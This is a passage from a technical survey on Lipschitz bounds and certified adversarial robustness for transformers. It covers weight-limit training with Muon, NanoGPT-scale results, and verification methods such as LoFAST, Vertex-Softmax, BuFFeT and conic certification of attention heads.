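At ‖W‖ = 1/λ, the decay removes as much as the largest possible update adds, so the norm cannot rise past that point. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) proved in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that a matrix starting above this limit approaches it exponentially fast, and that a matrix within the limit stays within it. The soft cap works by the same balance, with Newhouse and colleagues computing α from the learning rate so that the cap removes at least as much as an update can add. They allow for updates up to 20% larger than η because Muon sets the update's singular values only approximately.

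Without decay or a cap, the weights can grow indefinitely even when each update is bounded, because updates in the same direction add up. *Musec* (2026) reported that the spectral norms of a NanoGPT-Medium language model reached 300 to 400 under plain Muon at a high learning rate. Clipping singular values in the optimiser kept them below 10. In a model with 500 million parameters, *Muown* (2026) traced the growth to the matrix rows, whose lengths rose along with the spectral norm. Freezing the row lengths stopped this growth.

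A limit on each matrix can also be too loose for the network as a whole. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies the weight-decay limits of all the layers to bound how fast the margin can change. With λ = 0.1, each matrix can reach a norm of about 10, so the bound for 24 such matrices is about 10²⁴.

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven weight-control methods on small fully connected networks for CIFAR-10, in 1,610 combinations of method, optimiser and settings. When used with Muon, spectral normalisation and both kinds of cap came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay, at a lower Lipschitz bound. Other methods, including orthogonal projection, lost more accuracy, up to four points. One method, spectral hammer, let the norm exceed its target.

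They then attacked two of these networks with similar clean accuracy. One, trained with Muon and the soft cap, had a bound of 15.2, and the other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. The network with the lower bound took larger perturbations to fool, and its accuracy fell more gradually as the perturbations grew. The two networks differ in optimiser as well as weight control, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cap.

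### Computing a bound for the whole transformer

Newhouse and colleagues' transformer has no normalisation layers. It uses the weighted average for residual connections. Its attention divides the query-key dot products by d instead of √d and multiplies the output by 1/3. The activation function is GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, divided by GeLU's maximum slope of 1.1289.

Calculating the Lipschitz bound takes two steps because the attention bound depends on token size. The first step is to find how large a token can become at each layer. Word vectors start with an RMS norm of at most 1. An attention layer can multiply a token's norm by at most ‖W_V‖ · ‖W_O‖ / 3, because attention only averages the value vectors. A feed-forward layer can multiply it by at most the product of the layer's two weight norms, divided by 1.1289. The residual connection then averages the old limit with the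 new one.

The second step follows a perturbation through the network. If the bound is L before a residual connection and the layer inside has constant L_f, it becomes

(23/24) · L + (1/24) · L · L_f

afterwards. For attention, L_f contains the size of the values times the size of the queries or keys, and both come from the first step. For a feed-forward layer, L_f is the product of the two weight norms. The published formula divides this product by 1.1289 as well, although the rescaled activation function already has a constant of 1. Correcting the slip raises the bound by about 6% if all the weight norms are 1, and by less than a factor of four if they are 16.

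If no weight norm exceeds 1, every token keeps an RMS norm of at most 1 and every layer is 1-Lipschitz, so the bound does not grow with depth. But each attention layer can then contribute at most 1/24 × 1/3 = 1/72 to a token whose norm can be as large as 1, and all 12 attention layers together can contribute at most 1/6.

The norm in these calculations is the largest RMS change to any one token, so a change of 0.01 can move every token by that much at once. With 768 features, this is a Euclidean length of up to 0.28 per token and 8.9 for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. At the output, the RMS norm averages over all the scores, so it can be small even when the two scores that decide the prediction change a lot.

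For these reasons, the bounds are not comparable with the image radii in earlier sections. Even on images, converting from the RMS norm to the Euclidean norm changes the bound considerably. The CIFAR-10 network with an RMS bound of 15.2 has 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so its Euclidean bound is 15.2 × √(10/3,072), or about 0.87.

### A small model with a bound below 2

Newhouse and colleagues first trained a transformer with about two million parameters, three blocks and 256 features to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it predicted 60% of characters correctly and reached a loss of 1.29. Andrej Karpathy's well-known baseline has a loss of 1.47 with twice as many blocks and more training steps, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that it may not have been carefully tuned. Their best model reached a loss of 1.20 with a bound of 6.02.

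This required weight limits of around 2 rather than 1. The researchers also had to give each residual layer half the learning rate of the next one, so that later layers learned faster, and they could not explain why this was necessary. Still, the result shows that a transformer can perform well on a small task with a small bound that holds throughout training.

### Results with 145 million parameters

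The larger experiment used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model similar to GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible, so the baseline is very well tuned. In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly, and the last column gives the largest single activation that Newhouse and colleagues observed in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model and weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
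|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, weight decay | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Limit 1, spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Limit 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.810 | 71 |
| Limit 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Limit 8, spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
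| Limit 16, spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| Same design, no limit | None | 0.7 billion | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

The model with a bound of 10 is a very poor language model. Its loss of 5.047 corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with about 27 for the baseline. Most of its bound comes from multiplying the final scores by 8. Without this factor, the scores would be too close together for the model to assign any token a high probability.

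Matching the baseline took a weight limit of 16 and four times as many tokens, though Karpathy's original version needed 8.9 billion. Training diverged without weight limits when the model had the same residual and attention changes and no normalisation. Weight limits thus stabilised training in place of normalisation, even when the resulting bound was useless for certification.

The LipsFormer row is only a rough comparison. Newhouse and colleagues trained it with Muon because AdamW did much worse. Its bound uses the Euclidean norm, unlike the bounds in the other rows. They also set n in the attention formula to 128, the number of features per head, although n should be the number of tokens. Longer sequences would give an even higher bound.

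The exact bounds are less stable than the accuracies. *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), a thesis from two months before the paper, gives bounds of 4, 600 and 10²⁷⁴, while the paper gives 2, 10 and 10²⁶⁴ at the same accuracies. Spectral normalisation is one source of error, because with only two rounds of power iteration per step, the weight norms ended about 10% above their nominal limit. A certificate would therefore have to use the norms of the finished model.

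### Fragile model or loose bound?

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ may be far too pessimistic, because the model's sensitivity to small changes in ordinary inputs must be much lower. The model multiplies matrices in 8-bit arithmetic, which rounds numbers by up to several per cent. If its sensitivity on ordinary inputs were anywhere near the bound, those rounding errors would swamp its predictions.

Repeating the two-step calculation with every weight norm at 16 gives a bound of about 10²⁷⁵. Lowering all the norms by 5% gives 10²⁶³, so the published figure is about what one would expect. The 12 feed-forward layers contribute only 13 of the 275 powers of ten. Attention contributes the rest, because the first step lets token size grow by a factor of about 47 per block and the attention bound contains the square of that size. Before the last attention layer, the permitted RMS norm is above 10¹⁸, so that layer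 alone multiplies the total by about 10⁴⁰.

The largest activation in the trained model was 160. A vector's RMS norm cannot exceed its largest entry, so if this figure covers the inputs to attention, real tokens have norms about 10¹⁶ times smaller than the calculation allows. Capping token norms at 160 lowers the bound to about 10¹⁰¹. Most of the exponent therefore comes from token norms that the model never approached on ordinary text. Newhouse and colleagues also suggest that the small activations are a sign that the bound is loose.

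Token size still accounts for nearly half of the remaining 101 powers of ten, because most attention layers contribute the square of the assumed ceiling of 160 to the bound. Part of the rest must come from the product rule being loose, which made the bound for the 110-layer linear network in the first section tens of millions of times too large.

But the size of an activation doesn't show how sensitive it is to the input. In the three-token example, attention's output stayed between −100 and 100, yet its slope reached 6,667. The 160 was also observed on ordinary text, and an attacker might find inputs that produce larger activations, so a certificate cannot rely on it.

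The largest activation in the baseline, 148,480, is also a poor measure of fragility. The baseline's normalisation layers divide out the size of a token before each layer uses it, and its activation function squares its inputs. Newhouse and colleagues replaced that function in their own models. Another baseline without weight limits, built with the Modula software library, reached 37.4% accuracy with a largest activation of 1,464. The gap between 160 and 148,480 matters for training in low precision, where very large numbers cause errors, but it does not show that one model is a thousand times more robust.

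The evidence therefore supports a loose bound much better than a sensitive model, but the true constant is still unknown. A constant of 1,000 would be 261 orders of magnitude below the bound and still far too large for useful certificates. Attacks and gradient measurements could provide a lower bound on the true constant. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compared the simplest lower and upper bounds across many kinds of network and found that the lower bound matched the network's behaviour remarkably closely. A lower bound cannot certify robustness, but it would help determine whether the upper bound is loose or the model is sensitive.

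Newhouse and colleagues ran their attacks only on the small image networks. Their released checkpoints, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, include those networks and the Shakespeare transformer but none of the 145-million-parameter models, so measuring those models requires retraining them first.

### Weight limits in larger models

Work from 2026 extends weight control to larger language models, mainly to stabilize training. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) caps the singular values of each update rather than those of the weights. Combined with weight decay, this also limits the weights. Models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters ended training with smaller weight norms.

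In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) hold the spectral norm of every hidden weight matrix at a fixed value. Their optimiser picks the best update among those that leave the norm unchanged to first order, then rescales the matrix to remove the small remaining error. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a model with 8 billion parameters that uses about 1 billion for each token, and a model with 200 layers. The method outperformed AdamW and Muon on all three. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, some activations under AdamW grew to about 100 times their size under the new optimiser.

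Strict weight limits are therefore compatible with good performance in models at least ten times the size of the speedrun model, but the bound from the product rule is still just as loose. Xie and colleagues got the best results when each matrix could double the RMS norm of its input. A simple feed-forward layer with two such matrices can stretch a change by up to a factor of 4. An ordinary residual connection raises this to 5, so the feed-forward layers of a 12-block model alone have a bound of 5¹², or about 240 million.

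## Certifying transformers that keep standard attention

A certificate for one image or sentence only has to cover the inputs near it. Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant in that region, so one can leave the layer unchanged and bound its behaviour around each input. But no single known constant covers every input, so each one needs its own calculation, which takes from a few hundredths of a second to many minutes.

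### Local sensitivity

Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* that a certificate needs only an upper bound on local sensitivity, not a Lipschitz constant. Local sensitivity is the furthest the output can move from its value at the original input X under a perturbation of length at most ε. If δ(X, ε) is such a bound, the margin argument from the first section still works with δ(X, ε) in place of L · ε, so the prediction cannot change if the margin exceeds √2 · δ(X, ε).

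A bound on the local Lipschitz constant is a stronger requirement, because it must hold for every pair of inputs in the neighbourhood, including pairs that do not contain the original input. In the earlier example of the tokens 0, t and −t, suppose t = 100 and only the first token moves, by at most 0.1. The steepest slope in that range is 6,667, so the Lipschitz bound on the change in the first output is 667. The output actually changes by at most 99.995, because the slope is steep only in a tiny region around zero.

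### The LoFAST bound

Havens and colleagues call their limit LoFAST. For a single head with a residual connection, the layer computes

F(X) = X + P(X) X W,

where P(X) is the matrix of attention weights and W is the product of the value and output matrices. A perturbation Γ changes the output by

[Γ + P(X) Γ W] + [P(X + Γ) − P(X)] (X + Γ) W.

The first part is the effect of moving the tokens while the attention weights stay fixed. It is linear in Γ, so its maximum length is ε times the spectral norm of one large matrix, written ζ(X), which power iteration can compute. This exact calculation treats the residual connection and the attention output together, whereas the product rule adds their separate bounds. For example, if attention with fixed weights returned −0.5 Γ, the product rule would give 1.5 and the exact calculation would give 0.5.

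The second part comes from the change in the attention weights. Each score is a product of two tokens, so Γ changes it by two terms that are linear in Γ and one that is quadratic. Softmax does not enlarge the change. Havens and colleagues compute the largest effect of the linear terms exactly, written m(X) here, and use a simple norm bound for the rest. The result is

δ(X, ε) = ε · ζ(X) + (ε/√d) · (m(X) + ε‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖) · (‖XW‖ + ε‖W‖).

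With several heads, ζ(X) covers all of them jointly and the second term becomes a sum over heads. Both m(X) and ‖XW‖ grow with the size of the tokens. The same product of the two makes the slope of dot-product attention unbounded, but here the tokens come from one actual input, so the product is finite. Havens and colleagues use 1 as the Lipschitz constant of softmax. Using the exact value of 1/2 would halve the second term, although the first term is larger in their experiments.

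LoFAST's bound is nearly exact for a single attention layer. At a perturbation of 0.1, a gradient attack moved the output by 0.286, so the true sensitivity is at least that large. LoFAST's bound is 0.294, which is 3% higher. The bound from SpecFormer, a 2023 method for vision transformers, is 197. SpecFormer keeps dot-product attention and adds a training penalty on the squared spectral norms of the query, key and value matrices. It uses the older, looser bound from the section on attention, with the factor n(n + 1).

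To cover a whole network, Havens and colleagues use the limit for one layer as the perturbation size for the next. Every layer other than attention must be 1-Lipschitz, which rules out standard LayerNorm. Even if each layer's limit is nearly exact, the limit for the whole network loosens with depth, because the worst perturbation for one layer may not produce the worst perturbation for the next. If every layer stretched perturbations as much as the one above, a perturbation could grow 25-fold over three layers.

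### Results on small vision transformers

Havens and colleagues compared LoFAST with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier based on bound propagation. They used 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and vision transformers with 128 features. The table gives certified robust accuracy at three Euclidean radii, and a dash means the verifier failed because of numerical overflow.

| Layers | Method | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Seconds per image |
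|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2% | 14.1% | – | 6.7 |
| 3 | LoFAST | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 0.055 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9% | – | – | 13.3 |
| 4 | LoFAST | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7% | – | – | 20.4 |
| 5 | LoFAST | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.094 |

LoFAST is more than 100 times faster than α,β-CROWN but certifies fewer images at the smallest radius. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on transformers with six or more layers. Neither method does well at a radius of 0.1, which is below the usual test radius of 0.141.

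The two methods work better together. On the three-layer network, Havens and colleagues ran LoFAST first and passed only the images it could not certify to α,β-CROWN. At radius 0.02, this cut the average time from 4.33 to 1.71 seconds without changing the certified accuracy. At 0.05, it raised certified accuracy from 14.35% to 20.03%, because each method certifies some images that the other misses. On photographs of house numbers, certified accuracy at 0.05 rose from 27.45% to 29.51%, and the time fell from 8.60 to 3.64 seconds.

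### How the attention weights affect the local slope

The bound of Yudin and colleagues in the section on attention depends on the size of the tokens but not on where they attend. Their main theorem adds this information. At an input X, the spectral norm of the Jacobian of one head is at most

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² ‖A‖ · max g(p)),

where the maximum is over the rows p of the attention matrix P, and ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix of tokens. The function g limits the slope of softmax. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in a row,

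g(p) = p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂).

g reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally. It falls to 0.135 when the two largest weights are 0.9 and 0.05, and to 0.005 when 197 tokens have equal weights. By this measure, attention is least sensitive when its weight is either concentrated on one token or spread evenly over many.

In Emadi's analysis, described in the section on normalisation, evenly spread attention is instead close to maximally sensitive. The results differ because Emadi allows every score to change by a given amount, so many small effects add up, whereas Yudin and colleagues limit the Euclidean length of the vector of score changes.

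Yudin and colleagues use g in a training penalty called JaSMin, which adds the logarithm of the largest g in each head to the loss. Minimising it pushes attention towards being either very even or very concentrated, and both have known drawbacks. Very even attention makes the tokens increasingly alike from layer to layer, while very concentrated attention can lead to large gradients and unstable training. A variant divides g by the corresponding quantity for the k-th largest weight, which puts less pressure on attention to concentrate on one token. They report that JaSMin makes transformers more robust and lowers their local Lipschitz constants.

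The formula gives the slope at X. A certificate requires the largest slope over the whole neighbourhood of X, where the attention weights can differ from those at X.

### Passing linear limits through attention

LoFAST tracks only the length of a perturbation. Bound propagation tracks each activation separately, bounding it above and below by linear functions of the input. Matrix multiplications and additions combine these bounds without further error. Each nonlinear operation needs new linear bounds that hold over the range of values its inputs can take. Finally, the program checks whether the lower bound on the predicted class's margin over each other class is positive.

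Shi, Zhang and colleagues worked out such limits for transformers in their 2020 paper, which also contains the LayerNorm experiment. The main new difficulty was the dot product. Suppose a query entry q lies between q_L and q_U, and a key entry k between k_L and k_U. Then (q − q_L)(k − k_L) cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

qk ≥ k_L · q + q_L · k − q_L · k_L.

The right-hand side is linear in q and k. The product (q − q_L)(k_U − k) gives an upper limit in the same way. If both entries lie between −1 and 1, the lower limit is −q − k − 1. This limit is exact at q = k = −1, but at q = k = 1 it is −3, while the true product is 1. With 64 features per head, a score is the sum of 64 such products, so the errors in their limits add up.

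The softmax consists of exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and products. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are both convex, so over any interval a chord gives a linear upper bound and a tangent gives a linear lower bound. More recent verifiers bound the softmax as a single operation. After the softmax, attention multiplies the weights by the values, which requires another set of linear bounds for products.

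CROWN is the best-known method of this kind. Its variant α-CROWN improves the slopes of the linear limits by gradient descent, and α,β-CROWN adds branch-and-bound, which splits a range into parts and verifies each part separately. In the example above, splitting the range of q at zero lowers the largest error of the lower limit from 4 to 2. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the function exactly linear on each part, but a product stays nonlinear after any number of splits. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2025) extends branch-and-bound beyond ReLU. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) states that exact and branch-and-bound methods can settle small cases but do not scale to dense softmax attention.

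### Solving the softmax step exactly

Vertex-Softmax, by Rezazadeh and Davoodi, improves one step of bound propagation. Once a verifier has an interval for each attention score, it needs the smallest softmax-weighted average of fixed values c_j, one for each token. Vertex-Softmax finds this minimum directly, while earlier methods first replace the softmax with approximate bounds.

Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value. The average is therefore smallest when the tokens with the lowest values have their highest possible scores and all the others have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by value, only the cut-off between the two groups is unknown, so K tokens require K + 1 candidates. For example, take the values 0, 3 and 6, and let the exponential of each score lie between 1 and 2. Raising the scores of the first zero, one, two or three tokens gives averages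 of 3, 2.25, 2.4 and 3, so the minimum is 2.25.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi first tested this on synthetic score intervals. They then applied it to MNIST handwritten digits, using classifiers with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. The perturbation limit is the most each pixel can change, as a fraction of its full range, so 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified images that each method certified.

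| Task | Tokens | Limit | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains are smaller for a full transformer block, which adds a residual connection and a feed-forward layer. Here Rezazadeh and Davoodi used whichever of the two methods gave the better bound for each rival class. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, this raised certified robust accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.02, for a network with 70.8% clean accuracy. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, where clean accuracy was only 34.6%, certified robust accuracy rose from 0.4% to 2.6% at a limit of 0.01.

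On an MNIST block, the exact softmax step took about 0.0002 of the 1.13 seconds per image, and computing the intervals it needs took nearly all the rest. CROWN alone took 0.11 seconds.

Vertex-Softmax also did well against slower methods on very small attention layers. With four tokens, 32 features and a limit of 0.03, it certified 50.0% of 24 test cases in about 0.04 seconds each. α-CROWN certified 25.0% in 1.8 seconds each, and branch-and-bound certified 29.2% in 395 seconds each. On a layer with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified more cases than Vertex-Softmax at 0.03 (41.0% against 33.7%) but fewer at 0.05 (6.7% against 16.3%).

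No method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals and the fixed values alone. Improving it requires using relationships that the separate intervals leave out, such as the fact that the same token determines both a score and a value.

### Better linear limits for the dot product

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the linear limits on the dot product. The lower limit of Shi and colleagues, L₁, has a counterpart that is exact at the opposite corner:

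L₂ = k_U · q + q_U · k − q_U · k_U.

When q and k lie between −1 and 1, L₂ is q + k − 1. It is exact at q = k = 1 and off by 4 at q = k = −1, the reverse of L₁. The higher of the two limits is always valid and never worse than either, but it is not linear. Carrying both through the network would make the number of limits grow exponentially. Liu and colleagues instead write the higher limit as

L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁)

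and apply a standard linear lower limit for ReLU, which replaces ReLU(x) with α · x for some α between 0 and 1. This gives the mixture (1 − α) · L₁ + α · L₂. With α = 1/2, the limit in the example is −1 everywhere, and its largest error is 2 instead of 4.

One version of their method, r-BuFFeT, sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. The other, o-BuFFeT, adjusts all the α values by gradient descent until it proves the prediction safe or runs out of steps. Liu and colleagues tested both on sentiment classifiers with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. For each of ten models, they measured the largest certified change to one word's vector in 140 test cases.

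With one layer, the results were close to those of Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified changes up to 1.8 times as large, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7-fold. r-BuFFeT sometimes did worse than Shi and colleagues' method, while o-BuFFeT did so in only one of the 1,400 cases. The table gives the average time in seconds for film-review sentences from SST.

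| Model | Shi and colleagues | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

The rule adds little time, while optimisation takes 16 minutes per sentence for the six-layer model. Liu and colleagues note that a region around a word vector may contain few other meaningful words, so a larger certified region does not necessarily cover additional realistic changes to a text.

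### Bounding a whole attention head at once

A verifier may fail to certify a prediction because the model is fragile or because the verifier's bound is loose. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) separates these two causes for a single attention head. It aims to find the largest value that a chosen linear combination of the head's outputs can reach when the input tokens vary within given regions.

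Ataei proves that finding an attention head's worst case is hard because it involves the product of a query and a key that both vary, not because of the softmax. The problem is NP-hard even with just two tokens whose entries each vary within an interval. If the score between them can vary by slightly more than 1, then, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always estimate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, so any fast verifier will give loose bounds on some heads.

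An attention head's worst-case output is easy to compute if the query is fixed and only the other tokens vary. The output is a ratio of two sums, and checking whether it can exceed a number λ can be split into a separate small problem for each token. The worst case is the λ at which the answer changes from yes to no. Ataei computed this in about 0.13 seconds per head on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads, and used the exact answers to measure the error of other methods.

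When the query varies, Ataei's conic certificate adds variables for the relevant products, such as an attention weight times the change in its token, and places convex constraints on them that all true products satisfy. An optimisation program then finds the largest output under these constraints, which is at least the true worst case. Because all the products appear in one problem, the certificate takes into account that the same token determines both a score and a value.

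This makes the error shrink faster as perturbations get smaller. If a token's score rises as its value falls, separate intervals still allow the highest score together with the highest value, although no input produces this combination. Halving the perturbation then halves both the error and the true change in the output, so the error can remain the same fraction of that change. With the conic certificate, halving the perturbation cuts the error to a quarter. Ataei proves this rate and shows that the certificate cannot have a better one.

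The next table gives the median error across all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, as a percentage of the output's range of movement. All tokens vary, including the query, and the first column gives the perturbation as a share of each token vector's length. The "Separate" column gives results for a simpler certificate of Ataei's that bounds attention weights and values separately, much as Vertex-Softmax does.

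| Perturbation | CROWN | α-CROWN | Separate | Conic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, half of which used a fixed query. The separate certificate was worse than CROWN for small perturbations and better for large ones. This dependence on perturbation size probably also explains why Vertex-Softmax helped more with larger perturbations. On the Fashion-MNIST blocks, it improved the lower bound for 31% of correctly classified images at a per-pixel perturbation limit of 0.01 and for 99.7% at 0.02.

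Ataei also explains why bound propagation is so loose. A perturbation of length ρ can change one feature by ρ, but it cannot change all 768 features by that much at once. A method that bounds each operation separately has to allow for the worst case in every feature. For the variance inside LayerNorm, this overestimates the second-order part of the change, which is what remains after removing the linear response, by a factor of 767. In tests on larger pieces of GPT-2 small, the analysis predicted a median overestimate of about 140 times for the second-order part. At the smallest perturbations, CROWN's bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times higher than predicted.

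Better slopes cannot remove this error. When Ataei gave α-CROWN up to 500 optimisation steps, its median error relative to the conic certificate changed by less than 0.1%. This fits with Liu and colleagues' results, where better linear bounds hardly helped with one layer and became useful only as improvements accumulated over several layers.

The conic certificate takes much longer to compute than CROWN, which took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head in the comparison. With a varying query, the conic certificate's median time was 22 seconds for a head that reads five tokens, 115 seconds for nine and 382 seconds for thirteen. At 382 seconds each, checking all 144 heads for one position in a thirteen-token text would take about 15 hours. The method also covers only single heads, so it does not yet certify any prediction of the full model.

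### Testing verifiers on networks known to be robust

Most verification benchmarks do not include known correct answers. If no verifier finds an adversarial input, the organisers of the annual verification competition assume that the network is robust. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) constructed 225 test cases with mathematically proven robustness. They ran five leading verifiers on them with a limit of ten minutes per case.

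The table shows how many cases each verifier solved for four of the constructions, with the average time in seconds. A dash means the verifier does not support the network.

| Network | Cases | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 (138) | 17 (140) | 17 (6) | – | – |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 (96) | 18 (70) | – | – | – |
| Contractive convolutional | 50 | 50 (61) | 50 (232) | 50 (4) | 50 (8) | 50 (2) |
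| ReLU with linked activations | 14 | 13 (70) | 6 (510) | 14 (21) | 2 (508) | – |

Linear attention replaces the softmax with a simpler formula that produces positive weights. In the ReLU networks, the input keeps at least one activation in every pair positive, but a verifier that bounds each activation separately cannot detect this.

Only three of the five verifiers could process softmax attention. They solved every case, but these cases are easier to verify than a trained transformer. Troxell and colleagues chose inputs for which each token has a clear best match, then proved that no allowed perturbation can change that match or move the attention output far enough to change the class. Their proof is a sensitivity argument similar to LoFAST's, so a formula had already established the results that the verifiers confirmed.

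Several verifiers wrongly reported adversarial inputs for robust networks, mostly because of rounding tolerances, for example when the test radius was 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest adversarial input. In a separate test on networks known not to be robust, a popular verifier returned false proofs of robustness because of a bug in how it handled alternative output conditions. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

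### What smoother layers would change

Havens and colleagues state that LoFAST's certificates on CIFAR-10 rely heavily on weights with controlled Lipschitz constants and on the exact treatment of the residual connection. But smaller weights also reduce the margin, so shrinking them further does not always produce more certificates.

Simpler normalisation helps bound propagation too. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, removing the division from LayerNorm increased certified radii by a factor of 25 to 100. Liu and colleagues also omit this division from their one- to six-layer classifiers, so their results do not directly apply to transformers with standard normalisation.

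The contractive networks in Troxell and colleagues' test, in which every layer shrinks perturbations, are weaker evidence. All five verifiers solved all 50 cases, but the score of the correct class is a large constant plus a small term that depends on the input, so these networks do not have to classify anything. The results show that verifiers can handle very smooth networks, but they don't show that a useful classifier can be smooth enough to benefit.

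Constraining the query and key weights should also tighten the limits computed by the other methods, although these papers do not test this. The largest error of the linear limit on the product of a query entry and a key entry is the product of their ranges, so halving both ranges cuts the error to a quarter. Trained models leave much room for improvement. In GPT-2 small, a perturbation of 1% of each token's length typically widens the score intervals so much that the upper limit on some attention weight is about 14 times the lower limit. Ataei's error bound for the conic certificate depends on the norm of the combined query-key matrix, and Ataei suggests penalising this bound during training.

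Replacing LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh should also help, because it removes the shared divisor that causes the 767-fold overestimate. A verifier would still make some error in approximating each feature's tanh curve, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The case for replacing dot-product attention itself is less clear. The squared distance in L2 attention expands to ‖q‖² − 2q·k + ‖k‖², which still contains the product of a varying query and a varying key, so a global Lipschitz constant does not remove the difficulty that Ataei identified. Cosine attention also keeps the product and adds a division, but it confines every score to the range from −τ to τ, so a small τ would limit the width of the score intervals. Havens, Rezazadeh, Liu, Ataei and their co-authors all tested dot-product attention, so their results do not show whether either replacement is easier to verify.

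## Whether a Lipschitz bound limits what a transformer can compute

A small Lipschitz constant prevents some transformer designs from concentrating attention on one token among thousands. On tasks that require this, better training cannot recover the lost accuracy. A small constant could also limit accuracy on tasks where the output must change sharply when the input barely changes, but this is mostly not a problem for classification.

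### Sharp changes and the distance between classes

Parity is the standard example of a task with sharp changes. The input is a list of bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones is even, so flipping any bit changes the answer. But if the bits enter the network as −1 and 1, two lists with different answers are at least 2 apart in Euclidean distance, so a 1-Lipschitz function can give every even list a score of 1 and every odd list a score of −1, whatever their length. The Lipschitz constant a task needs depends on how far the scores must differ relative to the distance between the inputs.

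Béthune and colleagues make the same point about classification in general. Rescaling a network's scores doesn't change its decisions, so a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can draw any decision boundary that a network with a larger finite constant can. They also prove that if some positive distance separates two classes, a 1-Lipschitz network can classify them without error. An ideal example is the signed distance function, which scores each point by its distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 almost everywhere, however jagged the boundary is. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce this function for a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve, on a grid of 160,000 pixels.

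The Lipschitz bound mainly restricts the margin. If a network with Lipschitz constant 1 must score at least m for one class and at most −m for the other, points from different classes must lie at least 2m apart. Béthune and colleagues show that the largest set of points such a network can label in every possible way is finite, and that its size grows roughly like 1/m raised to the number of input dimensions. For m = 0.1 and points in a ball of radius 1, ten dimensions allow nearly 10 million points. Images have thousands of dimensions, so the margin limits how close the classes can be much more than how complicated the boundary can be.

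Rescaling helps less when the size of the scores matters, as it does in regression and language modelling. With scores of 4.0 and 1.2, softmax makes the leading token about 16 times as likely as the other. Dividing both scores by 10 reduces the ratio to 1.3. Multiplying the final scores by 10 restores the probabilities but also restores the original Lipschitz constant.

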